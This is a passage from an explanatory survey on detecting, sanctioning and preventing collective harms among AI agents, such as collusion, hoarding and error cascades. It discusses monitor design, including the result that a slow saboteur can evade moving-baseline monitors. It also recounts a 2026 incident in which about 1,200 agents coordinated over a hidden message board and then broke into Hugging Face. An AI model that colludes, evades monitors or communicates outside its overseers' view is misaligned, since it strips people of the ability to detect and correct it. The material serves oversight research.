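The notices may also account for much of the effect. They included specific advice to "diversify across commodities", which the written ban didn't. The comparison had no regime with notices but no fines, or with fines but no advice, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

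This matters because the advice is close to what the collusion tier measures. In the last row of the table of firm behaviour, both firms diversify fully, yet they charge customers as much as if they had divided the market and still earn more than under competition. The study would grade them tier 0, so its measure of success would miss them, although the detector might catch them because their outputs are so similar. Profit fell 16% compared with the ungoverned regime, which suggests that competition did increase, though fines may account for part of the drop.

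Public thresholds also give firms a target. One condition for relief from penalties is a concentration of at most 0.65, which a firm can meet while making 77% of a product's output. With the costs above, two firms that each made 77% of a different product would still count as tier 3. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They also want to test markets with three or more firms, and firms that can talk to each other.

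The experiment is good evidence that an institution can change the behaviour of agents it can't retrain, and that a ban without consequences may not change it. It is weaker evidence that the fines caused the change, or that customers got the full benefit.

### Graduated sanctions for agents that forget

The sequence of warning, fine and suspension reflects an idea from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that she identified graduated sanctions as essential for sustaining cooperation. The first breach may be an accident, and a small penalty is enough to show the offender that someone is watching. Heavier penalties follow only if the breaches continue.

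A warning can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it later. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. For these agents, sanctions mainly contain harm. A rate limit slows the agent down and a suspension keeps it away from others, whether or not it learns anything.

In the ten-agent game, suppose an agent breaks the rules by withholding all its tokens whenever it can play. Its first breach brings a warning, its second a fine, and its third a five-round suspension. The agent remembers none of this, so it withholds in the first three rounds and then sits out the next five. The other nine lose 27 between them in each round it withholds, so over eight rounds they lose 81 instead of 216. During the suspension, they share a pot of 270 and get 30 each, as they would under full cooperation.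 All of this benefit comes from the suspension, which the warning and fine only delay.

An institution can partly make up for agents' lack of memory. The notices in *Institutional AI* repeated each firm's status every round, and Johnson would let agents and their operators look up their current sanctions. At higher sanction levels, the system would also notify the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. Notifying operators may be the best deterrent, because they remember penalties even if their agents don't.

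Johnson would also treat broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour one outcome suggest an attack. A broken agent would go into quarantine, where it would have less influence but get no mark on its record. If nobody repaired it in time, it would face ordinary sanctions. These ideas are untested, since Johnson's simulation of 100 agents didn't exercise the graduated sanctions.

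Containment fails if a suspended agent can return under a new name. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can clear a model's record by deploying a slightly altered copy, and that nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. Graduated sanctions are especially vulnerable to this because an agent treated as new would get only a warning for its next violation.

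### Rewards for reporting collusion

Colluders usually know more about their arrangement than any outside monitor. Competition authorities exploit this through leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel, as Idowu and colleagues recount. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Other members that cooperated got smaller reductions, based on how early and how fully they cooperated.

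Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules for agents, with the largest benefit for the earliest report. However, immunity may not be enough. In the duopoly, each firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. If the detector catches them in 10% of rounds and fines each 1,800, the expected fine is 180 per round, so each firm still gains about 176 per round from collusion.

If a firm expects the other to report, it should report first and avoid the fine. But if it expects the other to stay silent, reporting means giving up 356 to avoid an expected fine of 180, so it stays silent too. Immunity therefore starts a race to confess only if the firms already distrust each other. If only one round remained, a bounty of more than 176, paid from the other firm's fine, would make reporting worthwhile whatever the firm expected the other to do. With more rounds left, the firm gives up more by reporting.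 If the firms would otherwise keep colluding after each fine, even a bounty of 1,800 isn't enough once more than ten rounds remain.

Leniency also requires agents to be able to identify their behaviour as collusion, but a learning agent may have drifted into high prices with no representation of an agreement. Banerjee proposed a rule, described by Idowu and colleagues, that avoids this problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent to cut its price if the others respond by cutting theirs. Retaliation then can't hurt that agent, so in theory the agents race to cut prices and the platform never has to pay.

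A platform could also pay bounties to other agents that spot suspicious behaviour, or run dedicated observers that don't compete in the market. The main difficulty is verification. Agents might file false reports against competitors, and checking a claim about a neural network's behaviour can take a lot of resources. Colluding agents might also take turns reporting each other to collect the rewards. The reward therefore has to be large enough to break up collusion but small enough that agents can't make a profit from reporting alone.

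### Agents that police each other

All these schemes need a central body to receive reports and apply penalties. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and Hubner, 2024) argues that central coordination becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems. It proposes a programming language and an agent design that let agents represent norms and sanctions and help enforce them. Agents that deal with each other directly may also notice breaches that a central monitor misses.

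Peer enforcement is weak because the punisher bears the cost while other agents share the benefit. Suppose agents in the ten-agent game can spend one token to take three from another agent. Cancelling a free-rider's gain of 7 costs about 2.3 tokens. If the free-rider then contributes in the next round, each of the other nine gains 3, so an agent that punished it alone would still make a net gain. But the other eight gain the same 3 without spending anything, so each agent would prefer another to do the punishing. If the free-rider doesn't change its behaviour, the punisher loses its tokens and gains nothing. An institution avoids this problem by assigning the job of enforcement to somebody.

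Among learning agents, the clearest evidence for peer influence concerns rewards. The agents trained by Yang, Li and colleagues learned to reward each other for useful work without a central intervener. But they also learned to exploit a partner that their rewards had made cooperative. Central penalties had a more consistent effect in a simulation by Chica and colleagues, summarised by Idowu and colleagues. Pricing agents paid a penalty when their prices exceeded the market average, and collusion fell toward zero as the penalty grew. But the two studies used different games, so they don't show which approach would work better in the same system.

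Peer enforcement is riskiest against collusion, because a stable cartel already depends on members that watch each other and punish any that break the agreement. Giving agents more power to punish could therefore strengthen the cartel. An intervener could reduce this risk by letting agents submit evidence but imposing any penalties itself.

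## The case for preventing the pattern before agents are deployed

Fines, transfers and graduated sanctions all start after some agent has begun to do harm. Sceptics of live correction think this is too late, and some of the evidence above supports them. In the cumulative-sum test example, the free-rider had gained 35 tokens by the time the alarm came. In the shared-stock game of Willis and colleagues, one bad round empties the stock for good. A correction can also leave the cause in place, and then it must continue for as long as the agents run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperation collapsed once Baumann and colleagues switched off their intervener.

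Changing the design can sometimes remove the cause. In the ten-agent game, a contributed token returns only 0.3 to its owner because the pot triples it and splits the result ten ways. Suppose the designer puts the agents into five pairs, each with its own pot that still triples contributions. A token then returns 1.5 to its owner, so each agent does best by contributing, whatever its partner does. Welfare reaches 300 without a monitor or fines. This works only if small pots are as productive as large ones, which often won't be true.

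Advocates of prevention disagree about whether to change the agents, the environment they share or the number of agents allowed in it.

### Training agents for the group

Developers already train language models to behave well, but mostly one at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve business tasks either to a single model or to a team of copies with different roles. In one task, a news recommender could gain views by promoting misinformation. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Agents with narrow jobs ignored ethical concerns that nobody had written into their instructions. When an agent raised such concerns by email, others stopped writing to it.

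Better training of the individual model helped in some tasks. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks but stayed at 0.14 in the news task.

*Agent Bazaar* trains agents on what happens to the whole market. In its crash scenario, five firms sell the same product for up to a year. Each unit costs a firm 1, customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see, and a firm that runs out of cash leaves for good. When customers compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Instructing firms never to sell below cost helped, but even when all five had the instruction, more than 65% failed if customers could compare them all.

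The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE++:

1. The model plays a 32-day market against frozen copies of its original version.
2. A program scores the run on measures such as bankruptcies and price swings.
3. The algorithm makes the choices in better-than-expected runs more likely and those in worse runs less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.
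4. As more firms survive, the program reduces the number of firms that try to stabilise prices, which makes the market harder.

The stability score is the share of firms that survive multiplied by 1 minus a measure of price volatility. Training raised it from 0.39 to 0.64. A market with 20% of its firms bankrupt and volatility of 0.2 would also score 0.64. Survival among untrained firms in the same market rose from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms stopped the price war. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, since an open market will always contain some untrained agents. However, training reportedly progressed only to markets where three of the five firms were stabilising, so the benefit may be smaller where stabilising firms are rare.

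The second scenario is a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One fraudster runs several seller identities and advertises poor cars as good ones. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3, the fraudster drops it and opens a new one that starts at 0.8. Training a buyer raised its detection of fake sellers only slightly, from 88% to 92%, while the number of fakes grew from three to about seven. The buyer's purchase rate was still 11% for fake sellers and only 17–33% for honest ones, so part of its success may come from general caution.

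The trained model scored 0.79 overall on the benchmark, ahead of 19 others, including Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60. But the others had no training on these markets, and the score doesn't include the prices customers pay, since its "welfare" component is the market's survival rate. Prices in the crash scenario settled near 2, twice the unit cost, so a cartel that held prices at that level could score well.

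It isn't known whether the training works in other markets. The opponents were always copies of one fixed model, and according to the paper, robustness to agents that keep adapting is untested. More varied training partners might help. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training against a diverse set of partners was enough to produce cooperation. The agents learned to work out what kind of partner they faced during a game and respond to it. Each agent could therefore influence the other by how it played, and this mutual pressure pushed both toward cooperation.

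### Agents that care about welfare

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, give a theoretical argument for changing the agents. They model a prosocial agent as one that maximises

*u* + λ × *W*

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is welfare and λ is the weight it puts on welfare. In the ten-agent game, contributing a token costs an ordinary agent 0.7 and raises welfare by 2, so it contributes if λ is above 0.35. An urgent agent, which values each kept token at 4, would lower welfare by 1 if it contributed a token. It therefore keeps its tokens at any λ, which is the best outcome, and nobody has to set a charge.

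Their main theorem concerns rules that can't distinguish between some situations. If the best action differs between two such situations, a single rule may prescribe the wrong action in one of them. The theorem shows that self-interested agents then lose some welfare on average under any rule of this kind, while sufficiently prosocial agents can avoid the loss. The proof assumes a lot, including that the agents face exactly the same game in every situation the rule can't distinguish. The limit doesn't apply to the charge of 2.7 per token, because the urgent agent uses its own knowledge to decide whether to pay. It also doesn't apply if the rules can cover every contingency. In simulations with language models, though, prosocial agents preserved shared resources better than selfish ones under every type of contract tested.

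Training covers only the situations its designers thought of. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how many past rounds they remembered. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it remembered one round and 25% when it remembered 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases. Both models would have passed a test with short histories. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that deployment itself also changes the world the agents were trained for. In the used-car market, for instance, a fraudster could study the trained buyers and write different listings.

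Prosocial training also depends on model providers and users choosing to deploy it, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes. Some will have reasons to do the opposite. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users began to misrepresent products and spread disinformation.

### Designing the shared environment

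*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and come home with a catch. If nothing else changes, fewer boats will probably turn back next time. Bariach and Law consider training essential but want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

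Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, apply this idea to the rules an exchange uses to match orders. Most exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a seller offers a share at 100 and news makes it worth 101. The fastest trader can buy it at 100 before the seller withdraws the offer, so traders have an incentive to compete on speed. A frequent batch auction instead collects orders over a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Rival buyers then have to compete on price, and being a millisecond faster is worth much less. The exchange doesn't need to identify or fine anyone, but prices form less continuously.

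Inverso and colleagues want exchanges to state such rules in a formal language. In their model, compatible buy and sell orders react to produce a trade, better offers block worse ones, and unmatched orders wait for the next step. A designer could then try to prove that every possible run respects the priority rules, whereas a simulation checks only a sample of runs. The proposal is a position paper with no experiments. It separates properties that designers can build into the rules from those that depend on how agents respond. Collusion is in the second group, so a proof that an exchange matches orders correctly would still hold if all the sellers were in a cartel.

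Fixed rules also give agents something to adapt to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that institutions change as AI systems become more capable and incentives shift, which can create new risks to the whole system. Authority is another difficulty, since Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A well-designed market on one platform would then do little about harm that crosses to another.

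### Agents that revise their own objectives

One response to the problem of fixed rules is to let agents adjust their goals as conditions change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, propose this for systems such as self-driving cars and power grids. Their simplest example is an agent that hoards. It replaces its original objective *J* with

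*J* − α × *H*

where *H* measures its hoarding and α is the strength of the penalty. The agents revise such penalties in response to their effects on others and to what their peers expect of them.

In the ten-agent game, *H* could be the number of tokens withheld, and an ordinary agent would contribute once α passed 0.7. Li and colleagues model α as moving steadily toward an equilibrium value. If that value is 2.7 and the agent closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, α rises from 0 to 0.73 in three rounds. But the equation doesn't show how agents would find the right value, and Li and colleagues accept that the process may never settle.

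They also point out that an agent needs some standard for judging whether a new goal is better than the old one, and that if it can revise that standard too, its goals could drift anywhere. They therefore call for a fixed framework that limits revisions, and for ways to monitor emerging behaviour in real time. In their driving example, cars learn safe distances partly through minor collisions, so the proposal is closer to live correction by the agents themselves than to prevention. So far, only illustrative scenarios support it.

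### Limiting the size of swarms

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He wrote after several intrusions by OpenAI agents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that agents need human supervision and that people can follow only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". His concern is plausible because ten agents form 45 pairs that might coordinate, while 10,000 form almost 50 million.

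Such a ban would prevent important work. A limit of ten agents would have ruled out a project that Davenport himself reports, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed data from a human researcher who was close to a solution.

The ban would also miss many harms. The alliance that shut out agent B involved two agents, and the market-division experiments needed only two firms. A limit on each owner's agents wouldn't stop a thousand owners from running one agent each on the same overloaded service. Someone would also have to count the agents while they ran, so the ban would depend on live monitoring. A limit based on how many agents an operator can show it is able to supervise seems more workable, and it could rise as monitoring tools improved.

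### Where design and live correction need each other

The experiments by Baumann and colleagues show how the two can work together. Their Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt differ only in the payoff to a lone defector, which is 4 in the first game and 2 in the second. A permanent rule that took 2 from any lone defector would therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt. The table rearranges their results on that basis.

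| Permanent rule | Intervener | Mutual cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.004% |
| Yes | None | 0.004% |
| No | Active for 4,000 rounds, then off | 0.48% |
| Yes | Active for 4,000 rounds, then off | 99.6% |

The rule fails on its own because the agents start with a 25% chance of cooperating. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 0.75 on average and defecting earns 1.25, so both agents drift toward defection. The intervener can move them to cooperation, but without the rule they have no reason to stay there. A correction must therefore continue if the cause of the problem remains, as the sceptics argue, but a short correction can be enough once the design makes the good outcome stable. In these runs, the intervener knew exactly how the agents learned, which a real one would not.

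Prevention alone would be enough if every agent that could take part avoided the harmful behaviour in every possible situation, including those the agents create by adapting to one another. Designers could use training, incentives or built-in limits, but they would have to show before deployment that the agents met this condition. The owner of a closed warehouse who controls all the robots and has an accurate model of the system might come close. In an open market, participants can connect agents that the designers have never tested.

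## Can a harmful pattern be noticed and corrected in time?

Prevention can't cover agents that nobody has tested, so somebody has to monitor them while they run. How much monitoring helps depends on whether the alarm comes before the damage. A monitor can react sooner if its owner accepts more false alarms, but each false alarm may punish an innocent agent or stop useful work. Late alarms can also make the pattern worse, because they can lead to corrections based on old information.

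### What to measure

No single measurement reveals every harm. A rising Gini index can reveal hoarding, but the ten-agent game showed that it does not detect a collapse that leaves all the agents equally poor. Sellers whose prices rise and fall together may be colluding, though honest sellers' prices also move together when a shared cost changes. Load on a shared resource shows overuse directly, but a legitimate surge in demand can produce the same load. Message volume can reveal unauthorised coordination if the agents use a monitored channel.

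*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) measures the behaviour of a whole population of agents. The method repeatedly puts the same questions to every agent and represents each agent as a point, with agents that give similar answers placed close together. It then reduces each round's points to one number and raises an alarm if that number strays too far from its past average. The method doesn't require access to the agents' code, but it can't identify which agent changed.

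### A running alarm

Most measurements jump around even when nothing is wrong. The cumulative-sum test, which Alqithami's system also uses, copes with this by adding up small excesses. The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the rule in 1954:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *s*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest reading, *m* the normal level, *s* the slack and *S*ₜ the running total. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. Because the total can't fall below zero, low readings over a long quiet period can't accumulate and hide a later problem.

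Suppose a group of agents normally exchanges 20 messages a minute, and the intervener wants to catch a lasting rise to about 30. A common choice of slack is half the rise, or 5, so each minute adds the number of messages minus 25. In the table, a harmless burst occurs in minute 3 and the harmful pattern starts in minute 6.

| Minute | Messages | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
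| 3 | 37 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 31 | 6 |
| 7 | 28 | 9 |
| 8 | 33 | 17 |
| 9 | 29 | 21 |
| 10 | 32 | 28 |
| 11 | 30 | 33 |

With a threshold of 20, the alarm sounds in minute 9, the fourth minute of the pattern. A threshold of 10 would catch the pattern a minute earlier but raise a false alarm in minute 3, and a threshold of 30 would delay the alarm until minute 11. A simpler alarm triggered by any single reading above 35 would sound for the burst and miss the real pattern.

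Statisticians describe this trade-off with two averages, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies to the moment a language model starts making things up. The average run length is how many normal observations a monitor gets through before a false alarm, and the expected detection delay is how long it takes to notice a real change. If the readings in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a standard approximation gives these values:

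| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 40 | 5.6 hours | 8.3 minutes |
| 80 | 13 days | 16.3 minutes |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms far rarer. This trade-off is worthwhile if the harm builds up over hours, but it doesn't help against harms that happen all at once, as in the shared-stock game of Willis and colleagues.

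These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last. But agents reply to one another, so their messages come in bursts, and a real monitor would probably raise more false alarms than the table shows. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor for language models may work better if it looks for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones.

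False alarms also increase with the number of checks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* points out that a text of 120 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) gives a monitor about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. Similarly, an intervener that ran a separate test with a threshold of 40 on each of 100 agents would get a false alarm about every three and a half minutes.

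### When normal behaviour changes

The test also assumes that the normal level stays constant, but agents' normal behaviour changes as they learn. Helm and colleagues simulated five language-model agents that told one another facts, some of which changed over time. A monitor using a fixed baseline from an early period raised repeated false alarms as the agents updated what they knew. A moving baseline, calculated from the latest 200 rounds, avoided most of these.

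But a moving baseline eventually includes harmful changes too. The monitor can detect a sudden, lasting change only within 200 rounds, because after that the changed behaviour fills the whole baseline and looks normal. In another test, one agent began replying to the others with a planted phrase instead of answers. The monitor clearly detected the switch when it was abrupt. When the agent changed gradually, the measurements mostly stayed within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low.

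Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently slow saboteur can always evade a monitor that uses a moving baseline. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and catch every saboteur. One assumption in the proof is that normal readings are independent and steady, which they acknowledge isn't true even in their own simulation. Their method also calculated each round's number using data from later rounds, which a live monitor wouldn't have. Still, the problem seems real, even without a saboteur. A cartel whose prices rise slightly each week could evade such a monitor without trying to.

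A fixed baseline is still the right choice for quantities that learning shouldn't change. For example, if the agents are supposed to work alone, the normal number of messages between them is zero, however much they learn.

### How well alarms work on language-model agents

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied the cumulative-sum test to running language-model agents. The monitor works as follows:

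1. At each step, it records what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and which tools it used.
2. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's record.
3. The prediction errors feed a separate running total for each of the three kinds of data.
4. The alarm sounds when the largest total passes a threshold taken from healthy runs.

In the example runs that Dubey plots, the alarm came one step after the experimenter introduced a fault, such as a loop or a drift away from the goal. The whole process takes less than a millisecond per step. In one comparison, however, the monitor caught only 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. It also had to be calibrated for each system. When a version calibrated on one model was moved to another, it did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs.

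On the same runs, a simple program that recalculated the agent's stated total from the data it had received caught 60% of failures. It caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call. It raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, though with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. This kind of check works only if somebody can state exactly what a correct run looks like, but where they can, it seems clearly better than a statistical alarm.

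An early alarm also made repair possible. Dubey rolled flagged runs back to the agent's last fact-gathering step and restarted them there. This turned 45% of the failures into successes, compared with 16% in a control that just sampled again. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

Teams of agents are harder to monitor. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 2,300 records of agent teams working on mathematics, coding and general problems, and marked the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have saved the run. Dubey tried the statistical monitor on these records with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, and it caught only 4.8% of the failures, mainly because it had too little time. In 61% of the failed runs, no more than three steps remained after the decisive error,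 and the monitor caught none of these. It caught about half of the failures where nine or more steps remained.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small language model to read the record so far at every step and decide whether to continue or raise an alarm. When it raises an alarm, it must also identify the faulty step and the agent responsible. The best general-purpose model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is shown for comparison.

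| Result | Trained auditor | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |
| Failed runs with the exact step identified | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the true step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |

The two models were about equally good at finding the error, so the trained auditor's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a healthy run. On a separate benchmark of failures from other agent systems, the average distance between the step it flagged and the true error step rose to 1.62, still the best result. This distance measures how accurately the auditor located the error, which isn't quite the same as how long it took to detect it. Newer general-purpose models may have reduced the auditor's advantage.

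Both studies concern teams that fail at their task because a member makes a mistake. Hoarding and collusion may involve no mistaken step, and a cartel's members are succeeding at their task. There is no obvious reason to expect an auditor trained to find decisive errors to detect hoarding or collusion, so the results are encouraging for cascades of errors but provide little evidence about other collective harms.

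### Fining innocent agents

False alarms make a fine both unfair and less effective. In the ten-agent game, where an agent gains 7 by withholding all its tokens, suppose the intervener catches half of the agents that do this but also fines honest agents 5% of the time. Withholding then raises an agent's chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, so the fine *F* deters it only if

0.45 × *F* > 7

Because of false alarms, the fine must exceed about 15.6 tokens, where 14 would otherwise be enough. Each honest agent loses about 0.78 tokens a round on average, through rare but heavy fines. If all ten agents are honest, at least one still pays a fine in 40% of rounds.

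More generally, if the intervener catches offenders with probability *p* and fines honest agents with probability *q*, the fine must exceed *g*/(*p* − *q*) to deter an agent that gains *g* by offending. At the smallest fine that deters, an honest agent's average loss is

*g* / (*p*/*q* − 1)

An honest agent's average loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities of fining an offender and fining an honest agent, so requiring stronger evidence can help honest agents even if more offenders escape. If the intervener caught only 20% of offenders but fined only 1% of honest agents, the average loss would fall to 0.37 a round. However, the fine would have to be 36.8, which is more than the 30 an honest agent earns in a round. Dubey's statistical monitor catches 54% of offenders and wrongly flags 17% of honest agents. At those rates, the fine would be 18.9 and each honest agent would lose an average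 of 3.2 a round, more than a tenth of its earnings. An alarm this inaccurate is better suited to starting an inspection than to imposing a fine.

### How a late correction can make things worse

Suppose a shared service starts receiving 100 more requests a second than it can handle. In each round, the intervener cuts the agents' allowance by a share *k* of the overload it can see, but its information is *d* rounds old. If *e* is the overload, then

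*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* × *e*ₜ₋d

With current information and *k* at 0.8, the overload falls from 100 to 20 and then to 4. The table shows what happens if the information is two rounds old. Negative numbers mean the agents send fewer requests than the service can handle.

| Round | No delay, *k* = 0.8 | Two rounds' delay, *k* = 0.8 | Two rounds' delay, *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
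| 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | −60 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | −156 | −11 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | −26 |
| 10 | 0 | 215 | −16 |
| 12 | 0 | 109 | −1 |

In the middle column, the intervener makes three cuts of 80 before it sees the first one take effect, so it removes 240 from an overload of 100. It then overreacts in the other direction, and by round 10 the overload is more than twice the original. In a real service, some limit would stop the swings from growing forever, but the service would still alternate between overload and idleness. The same delay does little harm when the intervener removes only 30% at a time.

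Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives the exact limit. The system settles only if *k* is above zero and below

2 × sin(π / (4*d* + 2))

with the angle in radians. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the correction that the system can tolerate. If the agents also adjust to one another and that influence arrives with the same delay, it uses up part of the limit.

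Itkin looked for this effect in six language models. Three agents estimated quantities with known answers, and in each round a program suggested new estimates that removed half of an earlier error. The agents were told to follow the suggestions and their peers. When the program used the latest error, the group's average swung clearly to both sides of the right answer in 0–4% of runs, depending on the model. When it used an error five rounds older, the average did so in 58–100% of runs. This fits the theory, since a correction of one half is well above the limit of 0.28.

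But the experiment used only eight questions, and the program imposed the correction rule that the theory assumes. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, where another language model checked the answers, Itkin couldn't determine whether delay made errors fluctuate more, because agents often declined to answer and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. The danger is therefore well supported for numerical corrections that agents follow, such as quotas and rate limits, but not for ordinary fact-checking.

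Agents can also take advantage of a delay. Itkin's *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates 240 agents that gain more by behaving more radically but risk punishment. The chance of punishment depends on how radical the population was some steps earlier. If that earlier level was low, agents can misbehave with little risk of punishment, and by the time the risk rises, many may already have changed their behaviour. Itkin classed a run as a runaway if the radical share passed 40% at any point in its second half.

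Among learning agents, the share of runs that became runaways rose from 10% with no delay to 72% with a delay of 30 steps. More abrupt punishment also made runaways more common. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, they rose from 16% under the most gradual punishment rule to 64% under the most abrupt one. Agents that reacted only to the current alarm signal were completely stable without a delay, but 96% of their runs became runaways with a delay of eight steps. Learning agents did better, apparently because they remembered past punishments. Agents that ignored the signal never ran away, but a penalty couldn't have improved their behaviour either.

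An intervener with slow information can therefore reasonably either correct gently or halt the agents. With a delay of five rounds, correcting gently means removing at most about a quarter of the deviation at a time. This is too slow for a cascade, so a halt is better in that case. The system doesn't change while the agents are stopped, so the intervener's outdated information becomes accurate again, and it can work out the right correction before restarting them.

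The intervener can also combine the two by setting two thresholds for the running total. In the message example, a total of 40 could trigger a light rate limit and a total of 80 could trigger a halt. The rate limit would start after about eight minutes and would rarely do much damage if the alarm was false. False halts would happen about once every two weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists intermediate responses to an alarm, including an audit, a human review and the suspension of a single feature.

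### From first message to halt in 68 days

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how long detection can take in practice. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack was on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used it, according to METR (2026), which investigated the incident independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the incident.

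| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the shared service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security response, which later clears the board as a side effect |
| 8 July | The agents have a message board again |
| 19 July | A security alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the runs |

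OpenAI began stopping the runs 68 days after the first message, and poor detection explains only part of that delay, because a team had seen the message board within about two weeks. The people who led the response in July didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. Clearing the board removed the pattern for at most a few days, because the agents still had the same reasons to communicate. Nobody checked whether the messages had stopped for good, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the board's return.

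Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A count of the messages should have been easy to interpret, since the normal level was zero, but OpenAI wasn't counting messages on the service they used. The programs it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning didn't run on these evaluations either. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

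OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors would catch a new kind of pattern. The warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI has therefore changed its response as well as its monitoring. It now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and is working toward automatic shutdown. The rule limits how long uncertainty can delay a pause, but it depends on severe false alarms being rare. Even at the 2.4% false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues achieved, an auditor would flag about 240 of every 10,000 harmless runs. If all those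 alarms counted as severe, staff would have to investigate each one or pause harmless work.

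## Can a collective harm be assigned to particular agents?

An alarm can show that something is wrong without showing which agents caused it. An intervener can still halt the system, cap every agent's requests or divide a resource equally without finding a culprit. But fines and graduated sanctions have to fall on particular agents, so they depend on attribution, which means working out how much each agent contributed to the harm.

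Attribution is easy in the basic ten-agent game. Each withheld token lowers the other nine agents' combined payoff by 2.7, whatever anyone else does, so the intervener only has to count the tokens each agent withheld. Attribution gets hard when the harm depends on a combination of actions, as in the version where the pot returns nothing unless it holds at least 80 tokens.

### When no single agent made the difference

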